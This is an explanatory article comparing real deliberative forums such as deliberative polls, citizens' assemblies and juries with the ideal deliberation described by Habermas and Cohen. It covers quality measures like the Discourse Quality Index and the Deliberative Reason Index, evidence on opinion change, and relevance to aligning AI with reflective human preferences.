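# How closely real deliberation approximates ideal deliberation

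## What is ideal deliberation, and which real forums are compared with it?

Deliberation is discussion in which people weigh the reasons for and against a course of action before deciding. In the ideal form that philosophers have described, everyone affected by the outcome takes part as an equal, and only the merits of the arguments decide it. No actual meeting fits that description. But since the 1970s, governments, universities and civic groups have brought ordinary people together to deliberate on public questions such as health care, energy and climate policy. Political scientists have studied what those people said and how their opinions changed, which gives some evidence of how close real deliberation comes to the ideal. Democratic theorists have argued over that question for decades, and it now matters to people who must decide how AI systems should behave.

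### The ideal and its conditions

Much of the research starts from two philosophers' versions of the ideal, one by Jürgen Habermas and one by Joshua Cohen.

Habermas began from the idea that anyone who tries to convince another person, rather than threaten or trick them, has to suppose that reasons can settle the matter. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, listed the four most important suppositions people make when they argue: that nobody who could make a relevant contribution is excluded, that all participants have an equal opportunity to contribute, that they mean what they say, and that no coercion, external or internal, affects whether they answer yes or no. An earlier list from 1983, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, gives more detail on equal opportunity. Anyone may question any assertion, introduce any assertion, and express attitudes,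 desires and needs. A discussion that meets all these requirements is usually called an "ideal speech situation".

Habermas thought that these conditions together ensure that only reasons giving equal weight to everyone's interests can influence the outcome. If everyone concerned is present with equal rights to speak, anyone whose interests an argument ignores will object to it. Sincerity and the absence of coercion rule out winning by deception or threats. From this Habermas drew what he called the discourse principle, which holds that a norm is valid only if everyone concerned could accept it in such a discussion.

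The word "could" makes the test hypothetical, since a norm may pass even if nobody has ever held the discussion. But Habermas did not think a philosopher could run the test alone. He criticized Immanuel Kant for supposing that each person can imagine himself in everyone else's situation. In a society with many ways of life, he argued, people have to test a norm from their own understanding of themselves and the world, which nobody else can supply for them. His reasons for the ideal therefore favor actual discussion.

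Cohen (1989), in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*, described an "ideal deliberative procedure" against which to judge democratic institutions. On his account, outcomes are legitimate only if they could be the object of "free and reasoned agreement among equals" (quoted in Bächtiger, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2010, *Disentangling Diversity in Deliberative Democracy*). An online summary of the essay, *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (2011), gives the procedure four features. It is free, in that prior norms do not bind the participants and they can act on what they decide. It is also reasoned, the parties are equal both under the rules and in substance, and it aims at consensus. Participants cannot justify a policy just by saying they want it, because other people have no cause to treat that preference as a reason. They have to find considerations that others can accept too, which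 turns the discussion toward the common good.

Consensus is the feature that later writers have been readiest to drop. Cohen himself allowed that even ideal deliberation might not produce agreement, in which case a majority vote would end it. Curato, Dryzek and colleagues, in *Twelve Key Findings in Deliberative Democracy Research*, report that deliberative democrats have rarely endorsed consensus as an aim for real decisions. Leaving it aside, the two accounts come down to six conditions that an observer could at least try to check in a real meeting:

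- Inclusion: everyone whom the decision affects can take part. A forum falls short if, say, only retired graduates accept the invitation.
- Equal standing: each participant has the same chance to speak, to question others and to get a hearing, and wealth or rank outside the room brings no advantage inside it.
- Adequate information: participants know the relevant facts and have heard the main arguments on each side.
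- Sincerity: participants assert only what they believe, and justify it when someone asks.
- Freedom from coercion: nobody takes a position out of fear, whether of punishment, of a superior or of the group's disapproval.
- Decision by argument alone: opinions move because of what Habermas called the "unforced force of the better argument", and not because of who made it or how late in the day it is.

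Neither philosopher lists adequate information separately, but it follows from what they do list, since people who do not know the facts can hardly tell which argument is better. Sincerity, which Habermas does list, is the hardest of the six to check. Bächtiger and colleagues point out that a speaker's true orientation is difficult to verify, sometimes even for the speaker.

### Why the ideal is a standard and not a description

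Neither Habermas nor Cohen thought that people normally talk this way. Habermas conceded that rational discourses are improbable, "like islands in the ocean of everyday praxis", in a passage that Bächtiger and colleagues cite. He claimed that people who argue have to presuppose the ideal conditions, even if they constantly break them. Cohen made a similar point about power in a passage that Farrell (2009) reproduces in *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power*. He wrote that he and Habermas assume away inequalities of power to show what reasoned collective decision-making is, and so to provide models for actual arrangements. A firm that can move its investment abroad at little cost is unlikely to listen to its workers as equals in a discussion of labor standards. Cohen thought this affects when the ideal can reasonably be pursued but is no objection to the ideal. He added that powerful parties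 may need some outside pressure before they will listen at all, and that this does not turn their later reasoning into mere bargaining, any more than needing espresso to prove a theorem turns the proof into a caffeine high. A commenter on Farrell's post found the comparison too kind. The criticism has some merit, because a threat can push people toward a particular conclusion, which coffee does not do.

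Forums approximate the ideal to different degrees, so one broken condition does not make a forum worthless, and a pleasant, orderly meeting is not necessarily close to the ideal. In *Deliberative Distortions*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues place all discussion on a continuum, with the unattainable ideal speech situation at the top and talk without any substance at the bottom. They argue that most everyday political conversation falls much nearer the bottom because people know little, talk mainly to others like themselves and avoid disagreement.

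### The individual version: full-consideration attitudes

Habermas and Cohen describe an ideal group. Luskin and colleagues use a parallel idea for a single person, the full-consideration attitude, which is the view someone would hold about a policy with unlimited information and reflection. They treat this attitude as, by definition, the one that best fits the person's own values and interests. Other political scientists have used similar ideas, such as "enlightened preferences" and "correct votes".

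The definition allows a simple measure of how good an attitude is for the person who holds it. Put attitudes on a scale from 0 (fully against a policy) to 1 (fully for it). Let A be a person's actual attitude and A* the full-consideration attitude. Luskin and colleagues define the "appropriateness" of the actual attitude as

appropriateness = 1 − |A − A*|

Suppose a woman's full-consideration attitude to a carbon tax is 0.5. If she arrives at a forum with an attitude of 0.8 and leaves with one of 0.6, the appropriateness of her attitude rises from 0.7 to 0.9. If her full-consideration attitude were 0.9 instead, the same change would lower appropriateness from 0.9 to 0.7.

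Nobody ever knows A*, as Luskin and colleagues acknowledge, and they use it only as a conceptual touchstone. A change of opinion is therefore not evidence of improvement by itself. Researchers have to look for indirect signs, such as whether participants learned accurate facts, or whether opinions moved in patterns that social pressure would explain better than argument would.

Habermas's test for the collective ideal requires a norm that all could accept, while the individual ideal of full consideration requires only that each person see more clearly what they should favor. Two people with different values may have different full-consideration attitudes, and unlimited reflection might leave them as far apart as before. Luskin and colleagues therefore do not make the search for consensus part of deliberation.

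### The forums

Since everyday talk is such a poor approximation, researchers mostly study specially designed meetings. The main type is the mini-public, a small group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lottery, who deliberate on a public question. Grönlund and Setälä, in *Deliberative mini-publics*, name three features that mini-publics share: random selection, small-group discussion with a facilitator, and contact with experts. They write that mini-publics aim in many ways to create an ideal speech situation. Facilitators enforce rules of respect and reason-giving, though some are fairly passive chairs and others intervene a good deal.

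A deliberative poll begins with an ordinary opinion poll of a random sample of the population. Organizers invite the people surveyed to an event that often fills a weekend, and send them balanced briefing materials in advance. At the event, participants talk in small groups under trained moderators and question experts who disagree with one another. They then answer the survey questions again in private, and the result is the difference between the two sets of answers. Participants don't produce a joint statement, because the designers worry about group pressure. The designers want "a maximally reliable picture of a counterfactual public", in the words of Fishkin and Luskin quoted in the chapter, meaning the public as it would be if everyone had deliberated under good conditions. The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the method in 1988 and ran the first deliberative poll in Britain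 in 1994. Grönlund and Setälä count more than 100 since, in 29 countries.

Citizens' assemblies take much longer and end in a decision. Organizers usually draw members by stratified random sampling, with a separate lottery within each age group, region, income band and so on, so that the assembly resembles the population. Members hear from experts and discuss the evidence in small groups and in full session over a series of weekends. They then draft recommendations and normally vote on them in public. The French Citizens' Convention on Climate of 2019–20 had 150 members, and Climate Assembly UK in 2020 had 108.

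The citizens' jury is a similar but smaller forum, which Ned Crosby developed in the United States in the early 1970s, inspired by the court jury. Over a few days, one or two dozen people hear and question witnesses, discuss what they have heard and write a joint statement, which they adopt unanimously or by majority. An early citizens' jury in Minnesota dealt with health-care plans.

A consensus conference typically addresses a contested technology. The Danish Board of Technology held the first in 1987 to assist parliament. A lay panel spends preparatory weekends learning about the subject and has a say in which experts will appear. It then questions them over a three-day conference and writes a report stating a collective position. In the other designs, by contrast, the organizers normally pick the experts and could tilt the discussion by doing so.

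The trial jury is far older than any of these forums, and it decides a case rather than a policy. A court summons people by lottery, and the judge and lawyers may question and dismiss some of them. The jurors hear the evidence that the judge admits and the arguments of both sides, and receive instructions on the law. They then deliberate in a closed room, without a facilitator or an expert to consult, until they reach a verdict or report that they cannot. Serious criminal trials in the United States require unanimity, but English courts will eventually accept ten votes out of twelve.

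The table compares the five designs. The sizes and lengths for the four mini-publics are typical values from Grönlund and Setälä. Every design aims at all six conditions to some extent, so the last column is a judgment about which conditions each one emphasizes.

| Forum | Size | Length | Selection | Decision rule and output | Conditions the design chiefly serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative poll | 100 to over 1,000 | 2–3 days | Random sample | No group decision; private survey answers, added up | Inclusion, information, freedom from group pressure |
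| Citizens' assembly | 50–160 | 20–30 days, over weekends | Stratified lottery | Usually a majority vote; recommendations | Inclusion, information |
| Citizens' jury | 12–26 | 2–5 days | Lottery, often with quotas | Unanimity or majority; written statement | Information, decision by argument |
| Consensus conference | 10–25 | 7–8 days, with preparation | Lottery, often with quotas | Unanimity or majority; joint report | Information, decision by argument |
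| Trial jury | Usually 12 | Hours or days, after the trial | Lottery, then dismissals | Unanimity or a large majority; verdict | Information, freedom from outside pressure |

Habermas wanted everyone concerned to be included. In all five forums, a sample stands in for them, and people can decline to join it. The organizers of the G1000, a Belgian citizens' summit in 2011, aimed for 1,000 participants and got 704. Grönlund and Setälä note that almost no mini-public is statistically representative. Some of the meetings that researchers study don't use a lottery, such as the gram sabhas, village assemblies in India that are open to local voters.

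The decision rule involves a harder trade-off. A group that must produce a common text has good reason to answer objections, which is close to what Cohen had in mind, but the majority also has a motive to pressure the last dissenter. Fishkin's design removes that motive by not requiring agreement, but participants may then leave their differences unexamined. One forum probably cannot avoid both problems entirely.

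### Why the comparison matters for AI

Developers who want an AI system to respect people's values have to decide which values it should follow, and people's current opinions are often hasty, ill-informed or in conflict. One possible answer is to align the system with what people would agree on under ideal conditions. Nobody can observe that agreement, so developers would need evidence of it, and real forums are an obvious place to look.

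In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) propose that the most powerful AI systems follow the "will of humanity", which they define as the full set of every person's final, deliberate preferences among possible futures. This is closer to the ideal of full consideration than to Habermas's ideal, because it collects individual judgments without requiring agreement. They leave open how to combine these judgments into one decision. They concede that their construct is at best an approximation of a "perhaps unknowable ideal", but hold that deliberation, aided by software that lets very large groups take part, can detect enough of this will to be a useful guide.

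Whether a real forum can show what people would want on reflection depends on how its participants deliberate. If they mostly defer to the most confident speaker, their recommendations are weak evidence of this, and an AI system that follows those recommendations will pass the error on to people who weren't at the meeting.

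## How is the quality of real deliberation measured?

Researchers long judged forums mainly by how much participants learned and how much their opinions changed, as Lindell (2023) recounts in *Internal dynamics at work*. But a change of opinion is not by itself a sign of quality, and Lindell adds that people who learn a great deal sometimes keep their original opinion and understand it better. Some political scientists therefore check for suspicious patterns of change, such as small groups becoming more extreme. Others have tried to measure quality directly, mainly with the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), which scores what people say during a discussion, and the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which scores how well a group's policy preferences fit its members' reasons.

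### Scoring speeches: the Discourse Quality Index

Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003) designed the Discourse Quality Index (DQI) in *Measuring Political Deliberation* to show how far a debate falls short of Habermas's ideal speech situation. Coders read a transcript one speech at a time, counting each interruption as a separate speech. They code a speech only if it contains a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or should not happen, and they skip clarifying questions and asides. They code each relevant speech in seven categories.

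| Category | Lowest code | Highest code |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0: an interruption disturbs the speaker | 1: the speaker can take part normally |
| Level of justification | 0: no reason for the demand | 3: at least two complete justifications |
| Content of justification | 0: appeal to the interests of a group | 2: appeal to the common good, meaning either the greatest number (2a) or the worst off (2b) |
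| Respect for groups the policy would help | 0: only negative remarks | 2: at least one positive remark |
| Respect for other people's demands | 0: only negative remarks | 2: at least one positive remark |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: the speaker ignores them | 3: the speaker acknowledges and values them |
| Constructive politics | 0: the speaker sticks to a position | 2: the speaker offers a compromise that fits the agenda |

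The team tried the scheme on a five-hour debate about women's issues in the British House of Commons on February 27, 1998. The level of justification depends on whether the speaker connects the demand to a reason. Cheryl Gillan, a Conservative, scored 0 because she asked the government to keep supporting a fair-play program for women without saying why. Her colleague Jacqui Lait scored 1 for suggesting that without receipts parents could spend their childcare allowance on washing machines, which hinted at a reason but didn't back it up. David Rendel, a Liberal Democrat, scored 2 for completely linking his demand to a benefit when he argued that taxing men and women separately would help abused wives find the courage to leave. Beverly Hughes of Labour scored 3 for giving three complete reasons to extend family-friendly employment policies to fathers.

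One speech can receive several codes for content. Jackie Ballard, another Liberal Democrat, criticized a cut in benefits for single parents. The coders recorded an appeal to a group's interests (0). They also recorded an appeal to the worst off (2b), because she spoke of people on income support who have no savings, and an appeal to society as a whole (2a), because she argued that forcing carers to work was not in society's best interests. Like every other speaker, she got a 1 for participation. She got a 0 for constructive politics because neither she nor anyone else in the debate offered a compromise.

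Two members of the team coded the 56 relevant speeches separately and agreed on 461 of 504 judgments, or 91.5 percent. That figure slightly overstates how reliable the coding is, because in three of the nine sets of judgments every speech received the same code, which left little room for disagreement. Without those three sets, agreement falls to about 87 percent. It was lowest for the level of justification, at 73 percent, with a kappa of 0.62. (Kappa corrects for agreement by luck, with 0 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement.) This is respectable agreement for such a subtle judgment, though two people who designed a scheme are more likely to read it the same way than two strangers are.

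Steenbergen and colleagues left any category that did not vary out of their composite index, since a constant cannot help distinguish one speech from another. Constructive politics dropped out because every speech scored 0. They added up the remaining categories, which were level of justification, appeals to the common good and respect for groups, and the average speech scored about 4 out of 6. A debate in which no one tried to compromise therefore scored about two-thirds of the maximum. The omission does not affect comparisons between speakers, but it is a serious problem for measuring how close the debate came to the ideal. Bächtiger and Lindell observe that researchers have never agreed on thresholds for high and low quality deliberation, and they suggest using a best-practice case as a benchmark.

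The DQI also leaves out several aspects of deliberation, some of them deliberately. Steenbergen and colleagues excluded sincerity because coders cannot observe it. They acknowledge that transcripts do not record tone of voice or body language, and that the index does not cover humor, which some theorists think helps to open up a debate. A survey of the index's development by Bächtiger, Gerber and Fournier-Tombs (2022) adds that it does not assess the substance of arguments. A speaker who offers two complete justifications based on invented figures still gets a 3. And because the coders score speeches, participants who stay silent throughout a meeting do not appear in the data.

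Later instruments fill some of the gaps. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (Flechtner, 2025) lists a Listening Quality Index, which Mary Scudder published in 2022 to assess how people listen in deliberative settings. It also describes attempts to automate the coding, which is slow for humans. DelibAnalysis (2019) was trained on speeches that people had already coded and then predicted the quality of online discussions. AQuA (2024) uses a language model with a separate add-on for each aspect of quality, such as respect or storytelling, and weights the resulting scores by how well they track expert assessments. Automation lets researchers study far more talk, but a model trained on human codes will also miss whatever the human scheme leaves out.

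### An assembly and a parliamentary committee on abortion

Speech coding is most informative when two bodies discuss the same thing. This happened, unusually, in Ireland in 2016 and 2017, when a citizens' assembly spent five weekends on the country's constitutional ban on abortion and a parliamentary committee then took up its recommendations. *Measuring Epistemic Deliberation on Polarized Issues* (2022) compares the plenary sessions of both. It measures cognitive complexity rather than using the DQI. Flechtner explains cognitive complexity as the ability to see and combine several dimensions of a topic and to tolerate uncertainty. Members of the assembly showed a deeper, more complex grasp of the subject. At the committee, experts and parliamentarians tended to adapt how they spoke to the more conflictual and strategic setting.

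The result for experts is less settled than the one for citizens. The political scientist David Farrell (2019), who had been the assembly's research leader, presented an earlier version of the research at a seminar under the same title. In that version, experts tended to speak in more complex ways, while what advocates and parliamentarians said was shallower and narrower.

These results don't establish that citizens chosen by lot reason better than politicians. The committee already had the assembly's recommendations and worked amid party competition, and the same people might have talked differently in the other setting. Complex speech also isn't always good reasoning, because a clever advocate can build an elaborate case for a bad conclusion. Coders can't tell whether a member felt able to speak freely, so Farrell, Suiter and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived discourse quality in the Irish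 Citizens' Assembly deliberations on abortion*, examined how the members themselves perceived the assembly's discussions.

### Comparing reasons with preferences: the Deliberative Reason Index

In *Deliberative reason index* (2022), Simon Niemeyer and Francesco Veri instead try to evaluate the outcome of a discussion without imposing any outside standard on its content. Their idea is that in a group that reasons well together, the more similar two people's reasons are, the more similar their preferences should be. Two people who weigh the dangers of nuclear power and climate change in much the same way should give nuclear power similar support, and if they weigh the dangers differently, their support should differ by a comparable amount. They don't have to agree, as long as their reasons account for the disagreement.

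*How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2024) explains the procedure using the example of a citizens' jury in Far North Queensland, Australia. Its 12 members considered the future of the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through the Daintree rainforest.

1. Participants rate 20 to 40 statements about the issue according to how far they agree. The Queensland statements included claims that erosion from the track was permanently damaging coral reefs and that the track mattered because it gave quick access to remote areas.
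2. They rank a few policy options, usually fewer than ten. The jury had five, from paving the road to closing it and restoring the land.
3. For every pair of participants, researchers calculate two correlations, one between their ratings of the statements and one between their rankings of the options. A correlation of 1 means that the two people put everything in the same order, 0 means that their answers are unrelated, and −1 means that they are exact opposites. Twelve jurors make 66 pairs.
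4. Each pair becomes a point on a graph, with agreement on considerations along the horizontal axis and agreement on preferences up the vertical axis. On the diagonal line where the two are equal, consistency is perfect. Researchers measure how far each point lies from it.
5. They average the distances for each participant and then for the group, and convert the result so that shorter distances give a higher score. Participants take the same survey before and after the forum.

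A simplified formula gives the flavor of the calculation. Let c be a pair's correlation on considerations and p its correlation on preferences. Then

DRI = 1 − (2 / number of pairs) × sum of |c − p|

Suppose three people form three pairs, at (0.6, 0.5), (0.2, 0.4) and (−0.4, −0.3). The gaps between the two numbers are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, so the average gap is about 0.13. The DRI is one minus twice the average gap, or about 0.73. The last pair disagrees about both the reasons and the policy, but it counts as equally consistent as the first. An average gap of 0.5 would give a score of zero, and a larger average would make the score negative.

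### What happened in the forums

In Queensland the score rose from −0.07 to 0.49 over four days. Before the jury met, its members agreed much more about the considerations than about the options. Niemeyer and colleagues blame this gap on the public controversy, in which environmental and development interests had both made misleading claims that polarized people. By the end, the jurors' agreement on the options matched their agreement on the considerations.

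The jury was the most dramatic of the 19 forums in the study, all of them in Western countries. Seventeen consisted of ordinary citizens and two of stakeholders, people with a particular interest in the issue. The DRI rose in 16 of the 19 forums, and in 11 of them the rise was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Taking part raised participants' scores by 0.113 on average, on a scale that in practice runs mostly from 0 to 1. Age, gender and education made little difference. However, the analysis covers only 387 of the 722 participants. In one forum it covers only 52 of 152, and nobody knows whether the missing members reasoned as well as the rest.

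A study in Uppsala, Sweden, included a control group, which most of the forums lacked. Its 20 members took the survey twice without deliberating, and their score fell from 0.40 to 0.28. Two other groups deliberated. The score rose from 0.34 to 0.53 in the one that began with a briefing on the norms of good discussion, and from 0.43 to 0.67 in the one that worked out its own rules and had some mindfulness training. The contrast with the control group is good evidence that deliberation had an effect. But the control group's score changed by 0.12 without deliberation, about as much as the average gain from a forum, so a change of that size in any one small group is weak evidence of an effect.

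Niemeyer and colleagues put most weight on group building, their term for activities at the start that prepare people to deliberate with one another. They grade it in five levels, from a brief greeting, through introductions and a briefing on norms, to participants writing their own rules and, at the top level, also receiving cognitive training. Each additional level was associated with a DRI about 0.08 higher. Group building mattered most when the issue was complex. Complexity lowered scores in forums with little group building, but not in those with the highest levels. The researchers were surprised that longer forums did no better than shorter ones.

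Forums that were expected to have more influence on policy tended to score higher on simple issues but lower on the most complex ones. The result for complex issues contradicts many practitioners' assumption that people deliberate better when something depends on it. Niemeyer and colleagues suspect that power tempts people to act strategically, and that complex issues give them more room to do so. These findings are tentative because the statistical model behind them uses only 16 forums to separate the effects of several overlapping features.

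Researchers have since added three Swiss mini-publics, bringing the total to 22 forums with 427 participants. The average gain was large, at 0.89 standard deviations, but only 14 forums showed a statistically significant rise, and one showed a significant fall. The researchers then looked for combinations of conditions that went with large gains. One was lay participants, a fairly simple issue and real influence on the decision, as in a forum about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. Another was lay participants, thorough group building, plenty of time, no vote and little influence. Gains were small or absent where stakeholders had real influence, and in short forums with a vote, no group building and little influence. In Valsamoggia, Italy, an improvised vote seems to have turned an open discussion into a contest between fixed positions.

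In this analysis, one forum was enough to establish a combination, but none of the 22 forums had both strong group building and a vote. The data therefore cannot show whether a citizens' assembly with strong group building would lose anything by voting at the end, as most assemblies do.

### Consistency and good reasoning

The DRI might rise because of conformity rather than better reasoning. Niemeyer and colleagues argue that conformity should lower the score, because people would agree on the policy without coming to share the reasons for it. But conformity can raise the score when people start with more agreement on considerations than on preferences, as they report participants did in many of the forums. Suppose a pair's agreement is 0.6 on considerations and 0.1 on preferences. If one of them simply gives in on the policy and their agreement on preferences rises to 0.5, the gap shrinks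 from 0.5 to 0.1 and the DRI goes up. Their other replies are stronger. Participants answered the survey in private, so they gained nothing by pretending. The gap also shrank for pairs who still disagreed about both the reasons and the policy, which a general drift toward agreement would not explain.

Participants might also absorb a framework from the experts without noticing. Niemeyer and colleagues think this is unlikely when speakers from several sides compete, and they found no sign of it in their own tests. They add that there is nothing wrong with adopting an expert's framework after reflection. That seems fair, but the index cannot distinguish reflective from unreflective acceptance, or true beliefs from false ones. One of the Queensland statements was that paving the track would benefit the environment. If every juror had wrongly come to believe this and therefore ranked the paved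 road first, the jury could have scored close to 1. The DRI allows high scores for shared false beliefs because it does not judge content, which is also why it can be used on divisive issues.

The survey can distort the score, so Flechtner stresses that its list of statements must be complete. If a juror opposes the road because of traffic noise and no statement mentions noise, her preference will look unconnected to her reasons. Writing a good list normally takes interviews and extensive reading of media coverage, so he tried to automate it.

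Pairs of people whose answers are unrelated can also inflate the score. If their answers are unrelated on both the statements and the options, the pair lands near (0, 0), which is on the line. *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index* (2026) points out that such pairs raise the score despite containing little information, and proposes a corrected formula. The size of the effect depends on the survey. With 30 statements, people answering at random would score roughly 0.1 on the simplified formula if they ranked five options, but more than 0.3 if they ranked nine, because chance correlations shrink as the list of options gets longer. Tired or bored participants make the problem worse, and it may also affect data from language models, to which *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) applies the DRI survey. Comparing the same group before and after deliberation removes part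 of the error, since the list of options stays the same. This doesn't work for raw scores from two forums with different surveys, which Niemeyer and colleagues warn against comparing.

### How much of the ideal the scores capture

The DQI and the DRI could easily give the same meeting very different scores. In a parliament where two parties are each perfectly united and oppose each other on everything, pairs of members from the same party would sit near (1, 1) and pairs from opposite parties near (−1, −1). Every pair would be on the line, so the DRI would be close to 1 even if no one had listened to anyone else. The DQI would be low, because coders would find plenty of disrespect and no compromise. A courteous jury could score high on the DQI and low on the DRI if its members justified their demands carefully but ended up with preferences that had little to do with their reasons. We don't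 yet know how often the scores diverge in practice. Niemeyer and colleagues propose using both measures in the same forums, but they left that for later research.

Each index covers only part of the six conditions of ideal deliberation. The DQI gives evidence that people offered reasons and treated one another with respect, which bears on equal standing, but it doesn't show whether those reasons persuaded anyone. The DRI comes closer to showing this because it tracks whether people's reasons and preferences fit together, and its private survey gives them less cause to hide what they think. Neither index checks whether participants had their facts right. A discussion can therefore score high on either index and still fall well short of the ideal. Bächtiger and colleagues report that studies of actual discussion suggest cases near the ideal are rare, though groups sometimes do surprisingly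 well.

Both indices are worst at measuring inclusion, because they cover only the people in the room. In one of the 19 forums, on climate change, the firmest skeptics behaved strategically while decision-makers were present, and walked out once they realized their views would not prevail. The group's DRI improved after the skeptics left.

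## Do participants change their minds because of reasons?

Participants in mini-publics often change their minds. *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions*, an overview by Involve, a British charity that promotes public participation, quotes James Fishkin's figures for nine national deliberative polls. Of 58 measures of policy attitudes, 72 percent changed significantly between the first survey and the last. Good arguments may have caused those changes, but participants might also have changed their answers because they liked the others in their group, copied a confident speaker or had answered the first survey carelessly.

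Fishkin argues that even an unchanged opinion deserves more weight after serious deliberation, because the person has tested it against opposing arguments. When opinions do change, researchers can't just ask people why, since people often don't notice the change. Researchers have to infer the reasons from whose opinions changed, in which direction, and how they compare with people who did not deliberate.

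### America in One Room

Some of the largest changes on record come from America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in Dallas from September 19 to 22, 2019. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, recruited 526 registered voters from its national panel, and all but three stayed to the end. Participants deliberated in groups of about 13 and, before and after the event, rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). A control group of 844 voters from the same panel answered the same questions over about the same period but received no briefing and did not deliberate.

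The researchers focused on 26 proposals that sharply divided the parties. On each, most Republicans took one side and most Democrats the other, and at least 15 percent of each party chose the extreme end of the scale on their party's side. The table gives the average ratings for some of these proposals.

| Proposal | Democrats, before → after | Republicans, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.9 → 5.3 |
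| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2 → 8.6 | 4.2 → 6.2 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.9 → 1.8 | 7.5 → 5.7 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 → 6.3 | 3.3 → 2.6 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 |

Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants leave first fell from 79 to 40 percent, and support for the trade agreement rose from 23 to 62 percent. The biggest change among Democrats was on the bonds for newborns, where support fell from 62 to 21 percent. The parties' averages moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, and the Green New Deal was one of the exceptions.

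On average, people who started at 0 or 10 moved toward the other side on all 26 proposals. They could only stay put or move in that direction, which makes this result less impressive. But the parties' strongest partisans still converged significantly on all 26 proposals after the researchers took the control group into account.

These results count against one skeptical view of deliberation. Psychologists have found that partisans tend to accept arguments for their own side uncritically and look for flaws in arguments against it, a habit called directional motivated reasoning. If partisans had reasoned this way in Dallas, a weekend of cross-party argument should have left them more entrenched. Fishkin and colleagues reply that people can also be motivated to get the right answer. They cite the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who found that this motive gets stronger when people expect to justify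 their judgments to others or think those judgments will have consequences. Deliberative polls are designed to create those conditions. The researchers also suspect that many partisans had never seriously considered the other side's case, so hearing it presented fairly was likely to change their minds.

Some details support this explanation. Democrats who became less supportive of expensive proposals raised relevant concerns about the national debt and about setting one minimum wage for regions with very different living costs. On average, participants moved to the right on the economy and to the left on the other four topics, so a simple political slant in the materials is unlikely to account for all the changes.

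But participants also came to like each other's parties more. On a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose by 13 points and Republicans' rating of Democrats by 14, while the control group's ratings hardly changed. Some people may have softened on a policy because they had warmed to its supporters. America in One Room cannot separate this effect from that of the arguments, because all participants went through the same program.

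### What people learn

If participants change their minds because of reasons, they should at least learn something. They did in a 2000 Danish deliberative poll on whether to adopt the euro. According to Involve, support rose from 45 to 56 percent and opposition from 37 to 43 percent, leaving almost nobody undecided. Participants' knowledge grew more than that of the general public, who were following the referendum campaign at the time. They learned the arguments they disagreed with as well as those they agreed with, which would be surprising if they were only looking for support for their own views.

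Critics of deliberation worry that already advantaged people will learn the most. The broadest evidence comes from the Citizens' Initiative Review, a kind of citizens' jury that began in Oregon. A panel of about two dozen voters spends four or five days studying a ballot measure, then writes a one-page statement for other voters. *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) pooled experiments on 13 of these panels in five states, with 10,872 respondents. The experimenters randomly assigned voters to read the panel's statement or to a control group, which saw either the official voter guide or nothing. They then asked everyone whether factual claims from the statement were true and how sure they were of their answers.

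Readers from every group gained knowledge. The gains did not differ detectably by sex, age, education or interest in politics, but Asian, Black and Hispanic readers gained slightly less than white readers. Among white voters, the share of answers that were both correct and confident was about 10 percentage points higher for readers than for non-readers, compared with 7 points among Hispanic voters. Some middle-income groups also gained a little more than people with lower or higher incomes.

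Ársælsson and Gastil tested whether differences in faith in deliberation or in prior knowledge explained the ethnic gap, and found that neither did. They suggest that minority readers may have doubted that a small, mostly white panel had considered their concerns. The gaps are small, and they concern voters who read a panel's conclusions, so they don't show which panel members learn most from deliberating.

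### Information or discussion?

Involve notes that researchers disagree about what changes opinions in a deliberative poll. It could be the briefing, private reflection, the experts or the small-group discussions. Some researchers credit information and private reflection, while others credit discussion. If a good briefing were enough, organizers could mail it out and save the cost of the meeting.

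*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) describes a 2002 experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, in which 133 people deliberated on whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share property tax revenue from new commercial developments. Everyone got a briefing on both issues in advance. A lottery then determined which small groups discussed the airport first and which began with revenue sharing. When participants took a survey halfway through, half of them had read about revenue sharing but had not formally discussed it.

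*Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary by the randomized-trial research network J-PAL, reports that people who had discussed revenue sharing changed their opinions dramatically. Those who had only read the briefing, and perhaps chatted about the issue over lunch, did not change theirs at all. Deliberation had a smaller effect on opinions about the airport, probably because people had already heard the arguments. In the previous year, the main local newspaper had run 74 articles about the airport but had mentioned revenue sharing only seven times.

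A larger experiment in Tanzania reached a similar conclusion. After the country discovered natural gas worth roughly fifteen times its annual economic output, *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 2,000 adults nationwide about what they wanted to do with the money. One randomly chosen group watched a documentary about gas policy. Another watched it and then spent two days in small-group discussions and question sessions with experts.

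Both groups learned about the same amount. The people who only watched the film showed no detectable change of opinion on any topic. Those who also deliberated became more supportive of independent oversight of the revenue and of selling gas abroad instead of subsidizing fuel at home. They also turned sharply against paying the money to households in cash. Because the researchers had assigned facilitators to groups at random, they could check whether participants had drifted toward their facilitator's views, and they found no sign of it.

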